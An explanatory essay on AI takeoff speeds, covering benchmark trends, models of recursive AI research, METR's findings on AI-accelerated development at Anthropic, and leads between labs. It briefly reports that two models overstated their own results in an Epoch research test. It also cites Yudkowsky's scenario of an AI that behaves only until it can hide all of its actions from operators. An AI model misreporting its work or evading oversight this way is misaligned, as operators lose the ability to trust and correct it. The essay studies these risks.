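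Christiano made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though it means that AI has large effects sooner, before the most powerful systems exist. It also makes a single winner less likely, because the builder of the first AGI would face rivals who already had AI nearly as good. If AGI had come in a sudden jump from the world of 2018, everyone else would have been unprepared.

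Yudkowsky objected that 95 per cent of the technology doesn't produce 10 per cent of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that contained most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered Flyer, but none did the same thing at a lower speed. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so output could stay on trend until an AI could get around them.

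These are good examples of individual products, but Christiano's claim concerns a whole field, and Yudkowsky conceded that an industry may earn some money before its final achievement. By 2026, developers were selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year, well before there was agreement that anyone had built AGI. The economic test remains open because world output is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

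### Why AGI might be an exception

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two kinds of historical exception to gradual progress. Sometimes hardly anyone is working on a problem, so a few people can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did. Other times a technology doesn't work until every part is in place, as with a fission bomb. Lack of effort can't be the reason for a jump in AI, where a single company has committed $900 billion to computing. Anyone who expects a jump at AGI therefore has to show that intelligence is closer to the second kind, with little effect until the last part is in place.

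AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines eleven arguments for a jump and finds none convincing, though it calls the question open. It may start out a little too sceptical of jumps. It calls large jumps extremely rare, based on about five verified cases, but Grace wrote in 2020 that the larger study had shown they were more common than she had thought.

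The strongest evidence for a jump comes from human evolution. By Yudkowsky's figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and they separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. A small improvement to an AI of roughly chimpanzee ability might have an equally large effect. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and social success, not for engineering ability. If it had selected for engineering, there might have been useful but somewhat worse engineers with much smaller brains. The group also suspects that humans owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to individual brainpower. Christiano adds that AI developers do aim at usefulness, so they should find the useful intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

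Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could learn almost anything. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics. Such designs therefore exist, he argues, and AI researchers could stumble on one too. He is right that they exist, but that doesn't mean AI will get there from less capable systems in one step. Yudkowsky himself noted that current training methods work differently, by having a system learn many shallow patterns across a wide range of subjects. Language models trained this way could do commercially useful work, unlike chimpanzees, while they still lacked much of what people can do.

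Another argument for a jump is that AGI may need only one more insight. If intelligence is simple, researchers might find that insight and gain most of the value of AGI at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps, so someone would have to show both that intelligence is simpler than most inventions and that simplicity tends to produce jumps. Christiano thought that progress in AI had depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered several counterexamples, including DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and its AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. Both surprised people in the field, but each advance was within one task, and DeepMind did not gain a similar lead in everything else.

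A third possibility is a threshold of generality, above which an AI can work out new kinds of problem for itself instead of needing separate training for each. Christiano expected developers to cross any such threshold early, even if the resulting systems were slow or expensive, because generality is so useful. The first general systems would then be rather poor. Yudkowsky found this plausible but thought it proved little, since a developer could soon give the poor system a hundred times more computing power.

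His favourite comparison is a nuclear pile. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that split *k* other atoms on average. If *k* is 0.999, one split leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, but raising *k* by 0.2 per cent, to 1.001, makes the reaction keep growing until something stops it. Grace had pointed out in 2015 that this threshold is separate from the jump in the power of explosives, though people often use "nuclear weapons" as shorthand for both. The comparison shows that smooth changes in inputs can have abrupt results. Whether AI has a similar threshold depends mainly on whether it can improve its own successors enough to keep the process going.

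Some people also expect a jump because software is so easy to copy, so one AGI could become a million within days. AI Impacts notes that this is true of every program. A new audio player spreads to millions of machines, but each already had a slightly worse audio player. Easy copying would multiply the effect of an AGI that was far better than anything before it, but it is not a reason to expect an AGI to be that much better.

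### What the AI record looks like

The AI trends in Grace's study were fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so regularly that a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its image-labelling contest, though the contest had a very short history.

The best single measure of recent models is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reports that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and found that progress had nearly doubled in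 speed. Reasoning models were the most important new method of these years, and their arrival seems to have sped up progress without causing a sudden jump in capability. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, so the speedup may be narrower than the index suggests.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this above the earlier trend but called it "just one data point". OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives 167 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was 7 points, or six months, early. Starting instead from o1, which scored about 143 that December, makes it only four months early. Some of this could be noise, since Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but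 not on software engineering* had given GPT-6 Astra 166, three points less than Epoch's later figure.

A six-month jump is tiny beside those in Grace's table, but the comparison is a bit unfair to AI. At the recent pace, a model would have to beat the trend by 140 points, more than o1-mini's entire score, to count as even a ten-year jump. Yet six months was enough to win Bostrom's twelve-month race. A method designed to find large historical jumps can therefore miss one that would matter between two laboratories.

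Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment in this reasoning test, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. The index would be expected to rise by only about 9 points in those eight months.

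The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the measure, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 21 per cent. The same two models were 5 points apart on Epoch's index.

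### How a pass mark can produce a leap

Some of the difference comes from how people build and score tests. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero, and the test gives developers a clear target. A new test also has no long earlier trend from which to measure a jump. Scoring with a pass mark can also make gradual improvement appear as a sudden rise in scores.

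Suppose that a freelance project has 50 steps, that an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The agent's chance of passing is then *p*⁵⁰. An agent that gets 92.9 per cent of steps right will pass about 2.5 per cent of projects. At 96.9 per cent it will pass 21 per cent, and at 98.2 per cent about 41 per cent. These three pass rates are the Remote Labor Index scores. If each step earned credit, the score would have risen by only about five percentage points. On real projects an agent can notice a mistake and fix it, but the example shows that the scores could have risen this much without a leap in the underlying skill.

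Grace found the same mechanism in two of her ten large jumps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because none of them could fly the 1,600 miles. In 1919 one did, about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record then reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once. The intercontinental missile was an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to start out very fast to cross an ocean, so the first to manage it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone following the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted this.

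Leaps of this kind can be real, because some jobs require a minimum level of performance. An aeroplane that can fly 1,500 miles is no use for a 1,600-mile crossing, and a client may have no use for a report with one serious error. In practice, it is hard to know which jobs are like this. Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but was the model to use for very hard or long tasks.

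There is little evidence so far of a single threshold that covers every kind of work. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with 170 on Epoch's scale for that subject, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a limited definition that covers only work on a computer, because it was often expert but fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI seems to be passing human ability in one kind of work after another, which fits Christiano's account better than a single threshold of generality. Yudkowsky could still answer that the decisive threshold lies at a higher level of ability.

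### From a better score to more power

Some sudden jumps in technology give their owners little extra power. In 1918, Germany's Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But the shells carried little explosive and were too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany lost the war that year. Likewise, an AI that makes a sudden jump on a reasoning test may be no better at anything that threatens an opponent.

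The atomic bomb let one aircraft do in a morning what had taken a great many flights with ordinary bombs, when the defender had time to respond. Yet explosive power had not become clearly cheaper, so looking only at a smooth trend in cost can miss a large change in what one side can do to another. Even so, the American monopoly on the bomb did not bring about a world government. Steady technical progress can also cause abrupt changes in power. Rockets improved gradually, but once they could cross an ocean, the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Yudkowsky worried about a similar step in AI, because a system that can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave, but loses that reason once it can hide all of them.

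A jump produces a winner only if whoever makes it also keeps the lead. If others soon catch up, AI improves overall but no one ends up in charge. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's record after about a week.

AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a scenario in which a project gains such an advantage without any sudden jump in AI progress. The leading project starts a year ahead and keeps its discoveries secret, but spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. By then AI has sped up research so much that a six-month lead equals between 15 and 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution.

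## Could AI that builds AI let one developer pull away?

A six-month lead can be worth decades of progress only if research becomes far faster than it is now. The usual explanation for such a speedup is that AI takes over the research, as Good imagined in 1965. Economists and forecasters have since worked out what that would require, and in 2026 an outside group looked for signs of it inside an AI company.

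### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divide the sources of AI progress into computing power and software. They define software as everything except the chips, including the design of the neural network, the training methods, the data and the tools that let a finished model act as an agent. They imagine an AI that can do every task in AI research, and hold the number of chips fixed to see how far better software alone could advance AI.

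Suppose this AI discovers a way to do the same work with half the computation. Its developer can now run twice as many copies on the same chips. The copies do research too, so twice as much research gets done, and the next improvement, which would allow still more copies, may come sooner. This loop needs no new factories, so it could run much faster than one that depends on better chips.

The workforce of automated researchers could be huge from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model of early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the first ones might be very inefficient. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

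AI software was already improving quickly with human researchers doing the work. By one estimate, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every eight months. By another, the price of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time for efficiency at about six months, and guessed that automated researchers might cut it to a month or two.

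Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Each further doubling takes more work, and the workforce may or may not grow fast enough to make up for it.

### Why 1 is the dividing line

The outcome depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software counts as twice as good if the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips. Cumulative input is all the research anyone has done on the problem so far. If a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of work, another 1,000 will double its cumulative input. With an *r* of 1.2, its software quality would then double 1.2 times, making the software about 2.3 times as good.

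In the simplest model, the speed of research is proportional to the quality of the software. Doubling the software takes 2^(1/*r*) times the cumulative input, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, and at double speed it takes 0.89 times as long. With *r* at 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. When *r* is exactly 1, the work and the speed both double, so the pace stays the same.

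If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, would take the following times.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |

AI can still improve quickly when *r* is below 1. Even the slowest case in the table would take two years to produce an improvement that would take five years at one doubling every six months.

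With *r* at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into a little over nine months. But software can't become infinitely good. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that no program will ever get the performance of a top expert out of a basic calculator. They therefore assume that *r* falls as software improves and reaches zero at some limit. They put this limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and admit that the range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

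### How large is *r*?

Eth and Davidson compared the growth of AI software with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that *r* was probably above 1. In their follow-up for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and adjusted it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
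| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably have worsened by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

The final figure is close enough to 1 that one disputed step can determine whether it is above 1. The first adjustment multiplies *r* by 2, a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If the later steps stay the same, using 1.7 gives an *r* of about 1.0 and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r* and give about a 60 per cent chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while, after AI takes over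 the research.

Their full model also allows for crowding. A thousand researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. At their middle values, each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 in the simple model. Since *r* also falls steadily, it drops below 1 when software has covered only a sixth of the distance to the limit. Progress then stops accelerating, though it may still be very fast.

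Most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from the first step, when AI replaces the human researchers. They assume 30 AI copies for each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In a simple economic model, this makes software progress 15 times as fast, and surveys of AI researchers imply between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8 because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy gains. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so with the chips fixed, an eightfold speedup in software makes overall progress four times as fast.

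They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Still, a takeoff of a few days, which Bostrom found plausible, is far outside their forecast. They don't expect even 30 years of progress in one year unless someone finds a fundamentally different way to build AI.

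### Would the researchers run out of chips?

Thinking up ideas is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Davidson and Houlden treat labour and computing power as equally important and partly interchangeable. Ignoring crowding, and with computing power fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times as much research, and ten thousand times as much gives a hundred times as much. More labour always helps, though by less and less. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1. If it were lower, a fixed amount of computing power would cap research no matter how much labour was added. For example, if every useful idea needs one experiment and the chips allow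 100 experiments a month, even the best researchers can't test more than 100 ideas a month.

Automated researchers could get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and making fewer coding mistakes. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden add that the most useful experiments are often nearly as large as a leading model. Developers have bought many more chips, but the leading models have grown too, so the number of these experiments they can run hasn't increased, yet software has kept improving.

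In a survey for the forecasting project AI 2027, researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by 40 per cent. If computing power were as important as labour, the formula would predict a slowdown of 68 per cent. The researchers' lower estimate mildly supports the case for an explosion, but they were guessing about a tenfold cut in computing power, so their answers are weak evidence about what would happen with 900 times as much labour per chip.

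In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used company data to estimate how well labour and computing power had substituted for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model found that the two were good substitutes, which would let an intelligence explosion go ahead. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back. The result therefore depends on what counts as an experiment. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, say that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

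Training time is another obstacle. If a new generation takes three months to train, having more researchers won't by itself produce one every week. A developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, but that would leave less for improving the AI. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model with this trade-off and reached the same broad conclusion.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If software matters this much, Davidson and Houlden's even split is too cautious. For example, if software had produced four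 fifths of past progress, an eightfold speedup in software would make overall progress 6.4 times as fast, instead of four times.

Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a developer may need relatively few chips to train the model it sells but many more to find out how to build it. A company with a brilliant automated researcher but few chips might therefore make little use of that researcher.

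### What AI did for AI research in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

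METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

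Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public figures also concern tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

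Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so software had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments are equally important to software, labour had to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, so by late 2026 the necessary increase might have been about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup from their internal models. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

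Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out training compute, but Anthropic also uses chips for experiments, and it had good reason to buy more of them as its researchers became more productive. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for the extra experiments. If AI made those chips worth buying, some of their effect is arguably due to AI as well. But a developer trying to repeat Anthropic's acceleration would still have to get the chips.

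Smaller studies also suggest that AI gives researchers substantial help, at least with programming. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good as before, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this report that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

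AI has been much worse at coming up with research ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method, and still did not fully solve the task. The test covered a single invention, so it can't rule out useful discoveries elsewhere. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that benchmarks of AI research mostly contain narrow tasks with easily verified results.

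Fable 5 could therefore help a person finish a defined research task almost twice as fast and still be nearly useless at inventing a new method by itself. Consistent with this, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The loop that Eth and Davidson describe has no people in it, but Anthropic's version in 2026 was only partly automated, and the work people still did could limit its pace.

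Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model meets it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress, but Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current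 ones.

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, in which each speedup leads to another, reaches superintelligence within a year. But METR's data show about one change of pace over about one year. A single doubling of speed could be the start of a self-reinforcing process or a one-time gain from handing programming over to AI.

### Faster for everyone, or for one developer?

Even if the acceleration were confirmed, it would still be unclear who benefits. Suppose two developers are level and only one becomes four times as fast. After a year it has made four years of progress at the old pace and its rival has made one, so the rival is three years behind and the gap is growing. If the rival instead speeds up by the same amount three months after the leader, it ends the year nine months behind at the old pace, which is a little over two months of work at its new pace.

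The best evidence on whether one developer might be accelerating alone comes from Google. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

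A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true, though the second sounds like a reversal. Improvements get harder to find, so a developer may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress at its usual rate. AI can then do a large share of the research without raising that rate.

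Nobody has published an assessment like METR's for Google or OpenAI, so the comparison relies on what each company chooses to measure and disclose. METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested either that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Under either explanation, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 would not measure how fast Anthropic is pulling ahead.

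Public scores show a similar modest speedup for the field as a whole. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is about 1.4 times the trend of 14 points a year, though two scores with margins of error of several points are weak evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched the record, so even if Anthropic's research is accelerating much faster than OpenAI's, Anthropic had not gained a lasting lead in released models by the end of November.

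Released models may not show how fast a developer is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with no change in the underlying rate, while the internal models show a faster trend. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI. A developer whose research depended on an unreleased model could speed up for months before anyone outside noticed, and its rivals could not pay to use the same model. But OpenAI also has unreleased models, so this secrecy doesn't favour one developer in particular.

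Anthropic's redactions are a small piece of evidence here. The company told METR that they were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that it knows things its rivals don't know but could use. This suggests that Anthropic has a real lead, but also that a leak could shrink it.

### What three months would be worth

A lead of three months can be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast AI is improving. One measure of this is effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. The table below shows what a follower three months behind would lack if both developers improved at the same steady pace. The last column assumes that growth in the score on Epoch's index would speed up in proportion.

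| Pace compared with recent years | Size of the gap at the old pace | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Gap on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.5 points |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3.2 times | 7 points |
| 4 times as fast | 1 year | 10 times | 14 points |
| 10 times as fast | 2½ years | 316 times | 35 points |

If the pace of progress is unchanged, a follower three months behind trails by less than the five points between Fable 5.2 and the previous record. At ten times that pace, the same three-month lag amounts to nearly the three years of progress between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

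The gap also grows if progress keeps accelerating and shrinks if it keeps slowing down. Suppose that two developers go through the same loop in the simple model, with the second starting three months after the first and each one's first doubling taking a month. With *r* at 1.2, the leader's software is 11 times as good as the follower's at month 3, 55 times as good at month 6 and about 2,000 times as good at month 8. With *r* at 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks from 6 times at month 3 to less than 3 times at month 8. With *r* at 1, it stays at 8 times.

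The growing gap in the first case can't last, because the leader would reach the limits of software first and have to slow down. If the follower could still run its own research, it would reach the same limits about three months later. The leader's large advantage would be temporary unless it used that time to stop the follower or to get something the follower couldn't match, such as far more chips.

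## How far ahead is the leader today, and what closes the gap?

In late November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, and the best Chinese models were about seven months behind. The best open-weight models trailed by about as much, partly because many of them are Chinese. Whether such a lead lasts depends on how followers have been catching up and whether they can continue.

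### Turning a score into a time

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's earlier record. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3). But OpenAI matched the score about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it could not have built in that time. OpenAI must have been close to the same level already, so Anthropic was probably only weeks ahead.

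The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast AI was improving at the time. Before the speedup that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, gaining 5 points would have taken about eight months.

Measuring the gap is also difficult because developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count back to the leading model just above the follower's score, count back to the one just below it, or fit a smooth line through the releases, which scaling01 prefers.

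Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 153.2 in May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly more, 153.4, six months earlier. The record holder before Gemini 3 Pro was OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which had scored 150.5 a little over seven months before Alibaba's release. Alibaba trailed the leader of May 2026 by 8 points, or about seven months of progress at a steady 14 points a year. These three estimates of Alibaba's lag are close, but they would differ more if the leaders released models less often.

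### The leading laboratories

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026, no later model had led for 100 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders in that period, and they typically led for about seven weeks.

Companies have led for longer than their individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Together they kept OpenAI ahead for more than six months, though neither model came close to GPT-4's record.

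Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. In June 2026 it put Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported at the time. In its later figures, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points, so it is reasonable to conclude that the two were level.

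The next table uses those later figures to compare nine developers around June 2026. It converts each model's point gap with GPT-5.5 Pro into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
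| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 months |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

Two American companies were well ahead of everyone else, and xAI was behind four Chinese developers despite having far better access to chips. Some of these gaps reflect release timing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, came out in February, so Google had probably made progress by June that its score did not show.

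The same two companies still led in November, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index.

### Open models and Chinese models

To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch AI took the best one available on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The four-month figure is the most generous to open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up.

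Other tests also suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that their developers tune them more heavily to tests they can see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute had put the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months that summer.

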